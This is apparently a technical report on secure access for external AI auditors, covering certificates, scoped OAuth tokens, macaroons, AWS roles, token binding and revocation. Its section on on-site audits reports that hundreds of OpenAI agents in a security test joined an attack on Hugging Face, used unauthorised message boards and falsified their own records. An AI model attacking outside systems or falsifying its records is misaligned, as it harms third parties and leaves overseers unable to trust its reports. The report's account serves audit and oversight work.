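| A government | As for an accreditation body; both also trust the government not to issue false certificates for its own purposes | The attacker can pose as any auditor wherever developers accept the government's certificates |

A developer that issues its own certificates doesn't have to rely on anyone else's security, but the auditor has more work to do. If Example Audits has 20 staff and works with four developers, it has to obtain 80 certificates, and any developer can delay an audit by signing slowly. A developer that controls the issuer could also create a second certificate in Anna's name and use it to make requests that appear to come from her. The developer's connection records would therefore be weak evidence in a later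 dispute over whether she exceeded her permissions. The records would be better evidence for both sides if the issuer were independent of the developer.

The auditor's own organisation knows best who currently works there. But its security may be weaker than a large developer's, and that weakness would also put the developer at risk. Limiting the names that the auditor may certify stops an attacker who compromises it from posing as a different auditor, but the attacker could still pose as the compromised one.

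A central issuer saves effort, since Anna needs only one certificate for all developers, but it also concentrates the risk. Suppose any issuer has a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a given year. If four developers each run their own issuer, the chance that at least one is taken over is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9 per cent, but each takeover affects only one developer. If all four rely on a central issuer, the chance is only 1 per cent, but a takeover affects all four. The expected number of developers affected is 0.04 a year in both cases. The central issuer reduces that number only if it is better protected than the issuers it replaces.

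In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. This also hurt its honest customers, including the Dutch government, which had to replace the certificates on its online services. If a central issuer for AI auditors failed in the same way, every audit in progress might have to stop until the auditors had new certificates.

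Governments already check identities for passports and company registers, so they could certify auditors well. But some governments also audit models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and would be certifying themselves. A developer might also hesitate to accept certificates from a foreign state whose intelligence services want to see its models.

As long as there are few auditors and no common accreditation, combining the first two arrangements seems best. The developer keeps its own issuer at the top and signs a certificate that lets each auditor certify its own staff and machines. Cooper and colleagues call a certificate from one issuer to another a cross-certificate, and note that an organisation sometimes trusts its own domain most. If an attacker takes over Example Audits' issuer, the developer can withdraw that one certificate and the other auditors can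 keep working. The developer could still forge certificates in an auditor's name, so auditors who worry about this should keep signed records of their own requests.

### The open banking precedent

European banks have for several years used certificates to recognise outside firms. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks must let licensed firms, such as the makers of budgeting apps, read a customer's account data or start payments if the customer agrees. A bank cannot require a contract first, so it needs to recognise companies it has never dealt with and know what each is licensed to do.

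The firm obtains a licence from its national financial regulator. It then applies to a certificate company that a national authority supervises under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. That company checks the firm's identity and its entry in the regulator's public register, then signs a certificate. ETSI TS 119 495, a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, defines extra fields for the firm's authorisation number, the name of its regulator, and its regulated roles, such as reading account information or initiating payments. The firm can present one type of certificate in mutual TLS and use another to seal messages, so that it can't easily deny later that it sent them.

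A single certificate covers both identity and accreditation, but different organisations are responsible for each. The regulator decides whether the firm is fit to do the work, and the certificate company vouches that the key belongs to that firm. The certificate alone does not give access to a customer's account. The bank also needs the customer's consent, so a budgeting app with a valid certificate should get nothing from the account of someone who has never used the app.

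AI audits lack much of what makes this work in banking. No regulator licenses AI auditors across the main jurisdictions, so an issuer would have no common register to consult and no agreed roles to copy into a certificate. The law requires banks to open their interfaces, but AI developers still grant most deep access voluntarily, so a developer can recognise an auditor's certificate and refuse access anyway.

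Consent also works differently in open banking, where a customer decides who may see their data and the bank has to respect that choice. In an AI audit, the developer owns the model, controls access to it and is the subject of the inspection. Access to a bank account is also fairly uniform across customers, while an auditor may need to fine-tune one model and read the internal states of another. A short list of roles would not capture those differences. Finally, open banking connects a very large number of banks and firms, which justifies the cost of a common system, while a dozen auditors and four developers could exchange keys at a meeting without one.

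Brexit showed another weakness, which is that a firm can lose its certificate when its licence is no longer recognised abroad. In 2020 the European Banking Authority announced that British firms would lose their EU certificates when the transition period ended, because their licences would no longer count in the EU, even though the firms' identities had not changed. Britain's regulator had to change its rules so that firms could identify themselves to British banks with other certificates. This weakness would matter more for AI, because an auditor in London testing a model made in California would face two legal systems from the start.

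### Dependence on signature schemes

All these arrangements assume that nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. An attacker who worked out an issuer's private key this way could sign certificates in any name without breaking into any computer.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The affected algorithms may include widely used signature schemes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from US government advice that the elliptic-curve schemes based on P-256 and Ed25519 are probably affected. Hurst (2026) replies in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the alternatives.

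A developer that sets up an issuer for auditors now can avoid the disagreement. Valsorda recommends that private issuers move to ML-DSA, one of the newer US signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the findings do not affect these standards. For issuers that cannot move to ML-DSA, Valsorda recommends 3,072-bit RSA or the larger P-384 curve. The developer must also remove old issuers from its server's trusted list, because the server will accept forged certificates if an attacker can break the key of any issuer on the list.

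### Stolen keys and missing limits

A thief who has Anna's private key can complete mutual TLS exactly as she would, since her certificate is public. If the key is an ordinary file on her laptop, it is about as easy to steal as an API key. The attackers who took METR's API key in March could have taken a private key just as easily if they had found it in a file. Certificates do protect against theft from the network traffic or the developer's user database, because neither contains anything a thief could log in with.

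Storing the key on a hardware device prevents copying, but malicious software on Anna's laptop can still use the device to sign while it is plugged in. Many devices require a touch for each signature, which makes this harder to do unnoticed. Nobody is there to touch the device when test software runs overnight, so a machine's key needs other protection.

Even when its rightful holder is using it, a certificate does not by itself limit what she may do. X.509 lets an issuer add custom fields, so a developer could list Anna's permitted models and documents there. But if she needed one more document on day four, the issuer would have to sign her a new certificate, even though her identity had not changed.

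## Limited-scope tokens: stating what the auditor may do

A token is a digital pass, issued by a server, that is valid for a limited time. Its scope is the list of actions and models it permits and the limits it sets. Because the token is separate from the auditor's certificate, the developer can change the permissions without replacing the certificate.

### How a server issues and checks a token

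The usual standard for issuing tokens is OAuth 2.0, which Hardt sets out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012). It addresses a problem much like that of shared API keys. Before OAuth, someone who wanted a printing company to fetch their photos from a photo-sharing site had to give the company the password to their whole account, and could revoke its access only by changing the password. With OAuth, the site gives the company a token that covers only the photos.

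OAuth has four roles. In an audit, the developer is the resource owner, which decides who gets access, and its model API is the resource server. The auditor's test software is the client. The developer also runs an authorisation server, which issues the tokens. The process goes as follows:

1. Before the engagement, the developer's staff record on the authorisation server what Example Audits may do.
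2. Anna's test software connects to the authorisation server, proves its identity with its own certificate, and requests the permissions it needs.
3. The server compares the request with the record. It may grant less than the software requested, but must then state what it granted.
4. The server issues a token, which might last an hour.
5. The software attaches the token to every request it sends to the model API.
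6. The API checks that the token is genuine and in date, and that its scope covers the request. If not, it refuses.

When the hour is up, the software repeats steps 2 to 4. A permission the developer adds on day four therefore appears in the next token, and nobody has to sign a new certificate.

The API can check what a token permits in two ways. The token may contain the permissions and the authorisation server's signature, so the API can verify it without contacting anyone. Alternatively, the token may be a random string that the API looks up on the authorisation server. Signed tokens are faster to check, but if the developer withdraws a permission at 10:05, a token that expires at 11:00 will still grant it until then. Looking up the token on every request avoids that delay, but the audit stops whenever the authorisation server is down.

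### Why "read" is too blunt

In basic OAuth, a scope is a list of words such as "read" or "write", and whoever runs the authorisation server decides what they mean. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, point out that "read" could apply to a person's email as well as to their cloud storage. On a model API, it could mean reading the model's answers, its reasoning text, the probability of each word, or the weights. As with "AL1", the developer and the auditor might agree on "read" and find out on the first day of the audit that they meant different things.

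If a developer invented more precise words, such as "preview-text-filters-off", it would need 24 of them to cover three models, four functions and two safeguard settings, and a different word for every spending limit.

Lodderstedt and colleagues replace the words with named fields. In their main example, a request to make a payment specifies the currency, the amount (123.50 euros), the recipient and the recipient's account. The standard defines some common fields, including the location of a resource, the permitted actions and the kinds of data. Each API can add its own fields.

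An entry grants every combination of the values in these common fields. If a single entry lists the locations of two models and the actions "query" and "fine-tune", the holder may fine-tune both models. To allow fine-tuning on only one of them, the developer has to write two entries. It is easy to write a single entry by mistake, because it is shorter and looks much the same.

The standard also requires the authorisation server to reject any entry with an unknown field or an invalid value. Suppose Anna requests a token with a low spending limit for an untested script, but misspells the limit's field name. A server that skipped the misspelled field would issue a token without the limit. Under Hardt's original standard, servers must ignore request parameters they don't recognise, so the stricter rule helps prevent this mistake.

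The standard does not define any fields for AI models, so each developer has to write its own. A developer must decide, for example, whether permission to fine-tune a model includes permission to query the result. There is also no general way to tell whether one set of permissions is narrower than another, since "write" includes "read" on some systems but not others. Unless they agree on common definitions, four developers could all follow the standard and still give an auditor four incompatible sets of fields.

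### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Anna may want to give a script fewer permissions than she has. She can request a narrower token from the authorisation server, or use a type of token that its holder can restrict without contacting the server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such a token. The holder adds conditions, called caveats, and nobody who receives the restricted token can remove them.

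The method uses a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but it is not feasible to work back from the code to the key. To issue a token, the server applies H to its own secret key K and a random number N:

s₀ = H(K, N)

The token consists of N and s₀. To restrict it to text output, Anna uses s₀ as the key and the new condition as the message. She then adds a time limit in the same way:

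s₁ = H(s₀, "function = text output")

s₂ = H(s₁, "time before 18:00")

She gives the script N, the two conditions and s₂. When the script sends a request, the API starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks that the request meets both conditions.

Someone who steals the script's token cannot remove the time limit, because that would require s₁, which they cannot work out from s₂. They can add a condition such as "function = fine-tuning", but all the conditions must hold at once, so the new token would permit nothing.

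A condition can also require proof from another organisation. For example, Anna could require recent confirmation from Example Audits' staff directory that the person running the script still works there. If that person resigned, the token would stop working once the last confirmation expired, even if nobody told the developer.

In the standard design, only a service that knows the secret key K can check a macaroon, so macaroons work better for one developer's API than as a pass accepted by several companies. Anyone who steals a copy of a macaroon can use it within its conditions. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons, although they can carry the usual OAuth fields as conditions. For a ten-day test with a few scripts, requesting narrower OAuth tokens is simpler. Macaroons are more useful to an auditor that starts hundreds of short-lived programs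 and does not want to request a token for each.

### A token for the ten-day test

The table shows a token for Anna's engagement, which runs from 1 to 10 March. Her test software received the token at 10:00 on 3 March. The model, Heron, is fictional.

| Field | Value | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Example Audits' test software, run by Anna Novak | Requests that the developer cannot trace to a person |
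| Location | The developer's pre-release model API | Use on other systems, such as document storage |
| Model | Heron preview, build 17 | Other models and later builds |
| Text output | Yes | |
| Reasoning text | Yes | |
| Word probabilities | Only for text that the auditor supplies | Probabilities for every word the model might have chosen |
| Fine-tuning | No | Any further training |
| Safeguards | Safety filters on or off | The version without safety training |
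| Requests | 40,000 a day, 300,000 in total | Use of capacity that other auditors need |
| Spending | $20,000 in total | An unlimited bill after a theft or a programming error |
| Token expires | 3 March, 11:00 | Use of an old copy |
| Engagement ends | 10 March, 18:00 | New tokens after the audit |

At 10:20, Anna's software sends build 17 a question about a dangerous laboratory procedure. It requests the answer and the reasoning text, with the safety filters off. The API accepts the request because the safeguards field in her token allows her to switch the filters off, which the developer would not let an ordinary customer do.

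At 10:30, the software uploads 500 examples and sends a request to fine-tune the model on them. The request is for the correct model, the token has not expired and there is money left, but the token's fine-tuning field is set to "no", so the API rejects the request.

At 10:40, a colleague of Anna's changes the script to use the newest version of Heron, which is now build 18. The API rejects the request because the model field permits only build 17. This is inconvenient, but without the check Anna might have unknowingly combined results from two models. The same check would stop someone who guessed the location of an unreleased model, as the group that reached Mythos Preview reportedly did.

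Both refusals should return the error "insufficient_scope", which is part of the IETF's standard for using OAuth tokens. If the software repeated the 10:20 request at 11:01 with the same token, the error would be "invalid_token". The software can fix that by requesting a new token, whereas retrying the fine-tuning request would not help.

A signed token does not change as Anna uses it, so the API has to keep running totals elsewhere to enforce the request and spending limits. Those totals must cover the whole engagement, which lasts 225 hours. If each hourly token came with a fresh $20,000, the real limit would be $4.5 million. The cost of an answer is also unknown until the model has finished writing it, so the API should set aside the highest possible cost before it accepts a request and release what is left over afterward. Otherwise, a thousand simultaneous requests could overshoot the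 limit.

### Test infrastructure and company records

Anna also needs the developer's own test results, which may be in storage the developer rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) advises customers to give outsiders roles instead of long-term keys. A role is a set of permissions that someone outside the account can take on temporarily.

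The developer attaches two policies to the role. The trust policy specifies who may use the role, here Example Audits' AWS account. The permission policy lists what the role allows, such as reading the files in one folder. When Anna needs the files, her software requests the role from AWS and receives temporary credentials, which expire automatically.

A read-only role prevents the auditor, or a thief using the auditor's account, from altering or deleting evidence. It does not prevent copying, so the developer must also limit what the role covers. In an example from AWS, an outside company that monitors costs gets read-only access to everything in the customer's account. An AI developer's account might include unreleased research and model weights, so an auditor's role should name specific folders.

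Roles also create a risk if the auditor has several clients. Suppose Example Audits runs a website where each client enters the name of the role that Example Audits should use. Its software collects the client's test records and displays a report. Two rival developers, North and South, sign up. Role names are not secret, and an employee of South guesses the name of North's role and enters it as South's own. The software asks AWS for that role. AWS grants it because North trusts Example Audits, and South's employee can then read North's records.

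AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes this kind of attack. The deputy is Example Audits, which holds permissions from both clients and used North's on South's behalf. Stronger authentication would not have helped, because the request really came from Example Audits.

AWS's remedy is an external ID, which identifies the client the auditor is working for. Example Audits assigns North the number 12345 and South the number 67890. North adds a condition to its trust policy so that the role works only for requests that include 12345. When South's employee enters the name of North's role, Example Audits' software sends South's number, so AWS refuses the request.

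The external ID works because Example Audits chooses the number and its software attaches it automatically, so South's employee cannot make the software send North's number, 12345. If clients could choose their own numbers, South could choose North's. The ID therefore does not have to be secret, though AWS advises against easily guessed values, such as the auditor's name. It also catches honest mistakes, such as an employee of Example Audits pasting North's role into South's project. But it does not protect against an attacker who has taken over Example Audits' software, because the attacker can send any number.

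The auditor should request each new role both with and without the correct external ID. If the request succeeds without it, AWS advises the auditor not to store the role until the client has fixed the policy. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* quotes a study by the security company Praetorian in which 37 per cent of 90 cloud security vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly. These vendors should have been better prepared than most AI auditors.

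External IDs are specific to AWS. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities* notes that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure instead gave outsiders access through accounts with keys. An auditor that uses the same software for several clients on those services should keep each client's credentials separate and have the software select them using its own records rather than client input.

### What a scope cannot limit

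A scope limits which functions an auditor can use, but not what the auditor does with the results. With 300,000 requests and 500 words per answer, Anna could collect 150 million words of the model's writing. She could use them to train another model to imitate the first (distillation), and every request would be within her scope. The reasoning text would make the copy better, because it shows how the model reached its answers.

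A lower request limit would make distillation harder, but Anna needs about 30,000 answers to look for a single rare behaviour, and she may have several to look for. The developer can leave out functions the test does not need. Charnock and colleagues warn that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. Anna's token lets her get these probabilities only for text she supplies, which is enough for her test and slows this kind of analysis. Beyond that, the developer has to check the request records for unusual patterns and rely on a contract that forbids training on the answers.

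Misuse of the model itself is just as hard to exclude. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version without safety training to help with a cyberattack. An auditor testing for that danger would send many of the same prompts, so the API cannot distinguish the two by their prompts alone.

A "read-only" token hardly restricts what an auditor can do with model weights, because anyone who can read the file can copy it, and the copy keeps working after the token expires. It is safer to keep the weights on the developer's servers and grant permission for particular operations on them. For example, Anna could submit a prompt and receive the model's internal states without having access to the file. Charnock and colleagues call such arrangements structured access.

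The developer can also limit how much data leaves its servers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If Anna can download only 10 gigabytes during the engagement, she can take at most 0.5 per cent of the model, even if she gets around the other controls. The limit protects the weights better than it protects the developer's ideas, since an auditor could learn a valuable training method from a single page. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer's hardware, may eventually allow deeper analysis without exposing the weights.

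A narrow scope can also damage the audit. Suppose that on day four Anna finds reasoning text that mentions a reward the model received during training. She needs the training records to understand it, but her permissions cover only the test results. Without the records, her report might describe the behaviour as unexplained or leave it out. In effect, the developer has decided what she can find by choosing the documents before anyone knew which ones mattered. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should be free to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge.

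It is better to start with a narrow scope and make it quick to extend, because granting broad access from the start would abandon least privilege. Before the audit, both sides name someone who can approve changes and agree on a deadline for decisions. If Anna has five successive questions that each need an extension, she will wait ten hours in total when each extension takes two hours, but her entire ten-day window when each takes two days.

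The server might grant some extensions automatically, such as another 10,000 requests or another file from a folder that Anna can already read, while a person decides whether to allow fine-tuning or weaker safeguards. Before allowing either, the approver should contact Anna by phone or in person, because a thief who has taken over her account could request an extension too.

The system should log every request, including those refused, with the reason for the request, the decision and the time taken. The auditor can then report any refusals that affected the findings. A reader who learns, for example, that the developer refused all four requests for training records can take that into account when judging the report.

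OAuth may soon make this easier. When an API refuses a request today, the error often does not identify the missing permission in a form that software can use. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for insufficient permissions, with structured instructions for fixing the problem. Anna's software could turn that error into a request for an extension, and she would only have to add the reason. The proposal was still a draft in June 2026, and a person at the developer would still have to approve any sensitive request.

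### Working on the developer's premises

Some material is too sensitive to send to an auditor under any token. The auditor can instead read it at the developer's offices, where the developer controls the equipment and what leaves the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information on-site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues mention document rooms, visitor escorts and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks.

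The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a well-documented example. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the three investigated. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, on 30–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August, and published their report on 26 August.

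The visit also had a scope, set out in an agreement rather than a token. The seven questions covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

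The investigators could not directly access data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI's staff supplied the datasets they requested. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI widened several of the limits that a token would normally set. The investigators analysed the records with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity filters interfered with the work until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million word fragments a minute. They used about $400,000 in free API credits over the six days. At that average rate, a $20,000 spending limit like Anna's would have lasted about seven hours.

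An initial selection of transcripts can leave out much of the activity. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 280 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. On the second, the investigators took a random sample of the messages the agents had sent each other. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to an agent in the transcripts they had been given. OpenAI later repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

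For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators estimated that these contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. They found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The falsified entries they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but the discovery changed how far anyone could trust the records.

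The investigators proposed a broader dataset on 3 August, and OpenAI provided most of what they needed 12 days later, on 15 August. OpenAI had explained that the full set would take substantial time to assemble, and the investigators had agreed to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. Even when a developer cooperates, an extension can take longer than Anna's entire engagement if nobody has prepared the data.

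When auditors work on site, much of the control is over what information leaves. After the first visit, OpenAI sent the investigators their own unfinished draft so they could keep working on it elsewhere. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They reported that it had removed nothing important except where the report noted otherwise.

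This arrangement gave the investigators far more than an ordinary API account would have, but it left them dependent on OpenAI's goodwill. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed dates also excluded relevant events. In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI had described both agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either. The narrow scope did let them publish within seven weeks of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a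 narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. That is a good reason to begin with a few questions, provided the auditor can ask more later.

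## Binding, expiry, rotation and revocation

A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. Suppose Anna's test software writes its 10:00 token to a log file by mistake. Until the token expires at 11:00, anyone who reads that file can query the Heron preview from any computer, with the safety filters off, and use up Example Audits' spending limit. The API accepts the requests because the token is genuine and unexpired, and the requests are within its scope.

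Even careful auditors can have their tokens stolen. *RFC 9449* cites flaws in encryption software and web services, such as the Heartbleed bug, that exposed secrets their owners had handled properly. An auditor's software also has to send its token to every server it calls, so a fake or compromised server can collect tokens and try them elsewhere. Binding a token to a private key removes most of this risk, because the token works only with that key, which the holder never sends to anyone.

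### Binding a token to a certificate

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *RFC 8705*, the mutual TLS standard mentioned earlier, tie a token to the certificate of the software that requested it:

1. Anna's test software connects to the authorisation server by mutual TLS, using its own certificate.
2. The server calculates the certificate's fingerprint, a 256-bit number that depends on every part of the certificate. Nobody can feasibly make a second certificate with the same fingerprint.
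3. The server puts the fingerprint in the token alongside the permissions, and signs the token.
4. The software connects to the model API by mutual TLS with the same certificate, and sends the token with its request.
5. The API calculates the fingerprint of the certificate used for the connection and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, it refuses the request with the error "invalid_token".

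A thief who copies the token from the log cannot get past the last two steps. The thief's own certificate has a different fingerprint. The thief could present the certificate for Anna's software, which is public and has the right fingerprint, but could not complete the connection without its private key.

The authorisation server has already established who the auditor is, so the API uses the certificate only to check that the sender holds the right key. It doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, so a self-signed one works as well as one from an issuer. If the auditor's software switches to a new certificate, its existing tokens stop working and it has to request new ones.

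If software that has registered for bound tokens connects without a certificate, the standard lets the authorisation server either return an error or issue an ordinary bearer token. The developer should have it return the error. Otherwise a configuration mistake on the auditor's side would remove the binding, and the tests would continue with no sign that anything was wrong.

### DPoP, a method without certificates

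Mutual TLS is awkward in web browsers and on services where a separate machine decrypts incoming traffic. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, binds tokens without it. The test software creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the software sends a short proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the request's address and type, the time, a number used only once, and a fingerprint of the token. The API checks the signature against the key identified in the token, and refuses a proof that is old or made for another address.

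DPoP gives somewhat weaker protection than mutual TLS. Its signature does not cover the prompt, so only ordinary encryption prevents someone from changing the prompt in transit. Someone who copies a proof can also reuse it at the same address for a few seconds or minutes, unless the API records each proof's unique number and rejects repeats. That is difficult when many servers share the work and keep separate records.

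Proofs can also be made in advance. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then uses them on another machine to avoid the bank's controls. An employee of Example Audits could similarly get around a rule about approved test machines. The API can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the API. Without that value, short-lived tokens still limit the damage, because a proof made for the 10:00 token won't work with the 11:00 one.

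DPoP adds little for an auditor that already has certificates. It is more useful where the developer cannot run mutual TLS all the way to its API. The developer then needs another way to authenticate the auditor, because a DPoP proof shows only that the sender holds a key.

### Thefts that binding stops

Whether binding helps depends on what the thief takes and where the private key is.

| What the thief does | Bearer token | Bound token, private key in a file | Bound token, private key in hardware |
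|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the token from a log or chat | Can use it anywhere | Cannot use it | Cannot use it |
| Collects the token through a fake server | Can use it anywhere | Cannot use it | Cannot use it |
| Copies all the files on Anna's laptop | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token anywhere | Cannot use the token |
| Runs programs on the laptop | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token while the laptop is online |

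The last row is the most serious, since malicious software can still sign with a key it cannot copy. Fett and colleagues accept that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code alongside the client. The attacker can even create DPoP proofs on the laptop and send the requests from somewhere else.

Hardware storage is still worth having. A thief can use a copied bearer token without returning to Anna's laptop, but hardware storage forces an intruder to keep working through it. The intruder then loses access when she shuts the laptop down, and the longer the intrusion lasts, the more chances someone has to notice it.

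### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Expiry means a credential stops working at a time the issuer fixed in advance. Rotation means replacing it with a new one on a schedule and retiring the old one. Revocation means cancelling it before it expires. Hurel and colleagues describe revoking access and managing credentials as core protections for every kind of evaluation.

If a thief copies a 90-day key on day 10 and nobody notices, nobody will know to revoke it, and the thief can use it for the 80 days until it expires. The auditor can cut this to 20 days by rotating its keys every 30 days and cancelling the old ones. If the developer notices the theft on day 11, it can revoke the key at once instead of waiting for rotation or expiry.

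Rotation can also prolong access that should have ended. A program that replaces Anna's key every month will keep doing so after her engagement ends on 10 March, unless the underlying permission also has an end date. With that date set, nobody has to remember to end her access.

### How long a stolen credential works

If a credential lasts for a time L and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment, it remains valid for L/2 on average after the theft. A stolen 90-day key works for another 45 days on average, while a stolen one-hour token works for another 30 minutes, a period 2,160 times shorter.

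The advantage is even larger when the thief is slow. If someone finds the credential in a log a day after the leak, the one-hour token has expired, while the 90-day key still works in 89 cases out of 90. Prompt detection narrows the gap. If the developer always notices the leak and revokes the key within two days, the key's average exposure falls to just under two days, about 95 times that of the token.

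How much a short lifetime limits the harm from a stolen credential depends on how quickly the thief can do damage. Truffle Security (2026) relays a Reddit post from a developer who faced $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of someone stealing their key to Google's Gemini API. At that average rate, a thief would spend about $850 before a 30-minute token expired. Copying a folder of internal test results might take only five minutes, so a thief could usually finish before a one-hour token expired. Limits on how much data the holder can download are more useful in that case.

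### Stealing the means of renewal

Many systems use a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that the authorisation server accepts in exchange for new short-lived access tokens. A thief who steals a refresh token with 45 days left can obtain hourly access tokens for 45 days, so their short lifetime gives the auditor almost no protection against this theft.

The August 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, the Salesloft chatbot mentioned earlier, shows how long such access can last. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least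 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift on 20 August. By then the thieves had taken data from hundreds of customers' Salesforce systems (SecurityWeek, *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign*, 2025).

Hurel and colleagues say the stolen credentials included refresh tokens. The tokens' lifetimes are not public, but the credentials worked for ten days, so either the access tokens lasted much longer than an hour or the thieves could renew them.

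After the tokens were revoked, any passwords and cloud keys in the stolen data kept working until each customer found and replaced them. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email service, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

An auditor could find itself in Drift's position. If Example Audits keeps refresh tokens for four developers in one database, an intruder who gets into it can reach all four. OAuth requires software that has its own credentials to present them along with a refresh token, so a stolen refresh token should not be enough on its own. But if the server stores the credentials and tokens together, an intruder can steal both.

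Renewing tokens with a private key held in hardware is safer, because an intruder can use the key but not copy it. The authorisation server should also refuse any renewal after 18:00 on 10 March, whichever credential the software presents. An intruder who gets in on day six of the engagement then has less than five days to renew tokens.

### Rotation with an overlap

If an auditor replaces a key everywhere at once, any machine that missed the change stops working. To avoid this, the auditor can create a new key while the old one still works, install it on all the machines, and check that nothing still uses the old key before deleting it.

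Infisical's *OpenAI Service Account* describes a commercial tool that rotates OpenAI credentials automatically, keeping two active during each change. The tool needs an OpenAI admin key to create and delete the service accounts, so an intruder who takes it over gains more access than any of the keys it replaces would give. Rotation tools therefore need at least as much protection as the keys they manage.

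Overlapping the old and new keys slightly weakens security. If the auditor creates a new key every 30 days with a two-day overlap, each key lasts 32 days, and a stolen one has on average 16 days left instead of 15. That added risk is reasonable because the overlap keeps tests from being interrupted. After a suspected theft there should be no overlap, because the thief could keep using the old key too.

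It is easy to skip checking that nothing still uses the old key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, which includes instructions for moving from API keys to short-lived tokens, warns that if Anthropic's software finds an API key, it uses that key instead of the newer method. A team that forgets to remove the old key from one machine will therefore see its tests succeed and may believe that the change is complete. To prevent this, the instructions have customers check which credential the software is using before they delete the key.

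### Revocation and its delays

Issuers traditionally cancel certificates through a revocation list, a signed and regularly published list of the serial numbers that servers should no longer accept. If the list comes out once a day, a cancelled certificate keeps working for 12 hours on average, and for up to 24. A server can instead check each certificate with the issuer as it arrives, through OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol). Cancellations then take effect sooner, but the server's operator has to decide what happens when the issuer doesn't respond. If the server lets the auditor in anyway, an attacker who can block the query can use a cancelled certificate, but if it refuses, a fault at the issuer stops every audit.

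Some servers don't check whether a certificate has been revoked. Campbell and colleagues leave that decision to whoever runs the authorisation server. OpenAI lets customers exchange a certificate for a token, and its *Workload identity token exchange* states that the exchange checks neither revocation lists nor OCSP. If Example Audits lost a certificate and only cancelled it with the issuer, a thief could keep exchanging it at OpenAI until it expired. To prevent this, Example Audits would also have to disable the setting at OpenAI that links the certificate to an account.

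Very short lifetimes make much of this unnecessary. To end an auditor's access, the authorisation server stops issuing new tokens, and the last one expires within the hour. Five-minute tokens would reduce the average wait for expiry from 30 minutes to 2.5 minutes. But Anna's 225-hour engagement would then need 2,700 tokens instead of 225, and a ten-minute fault on the authorisation server would interrupt every test.

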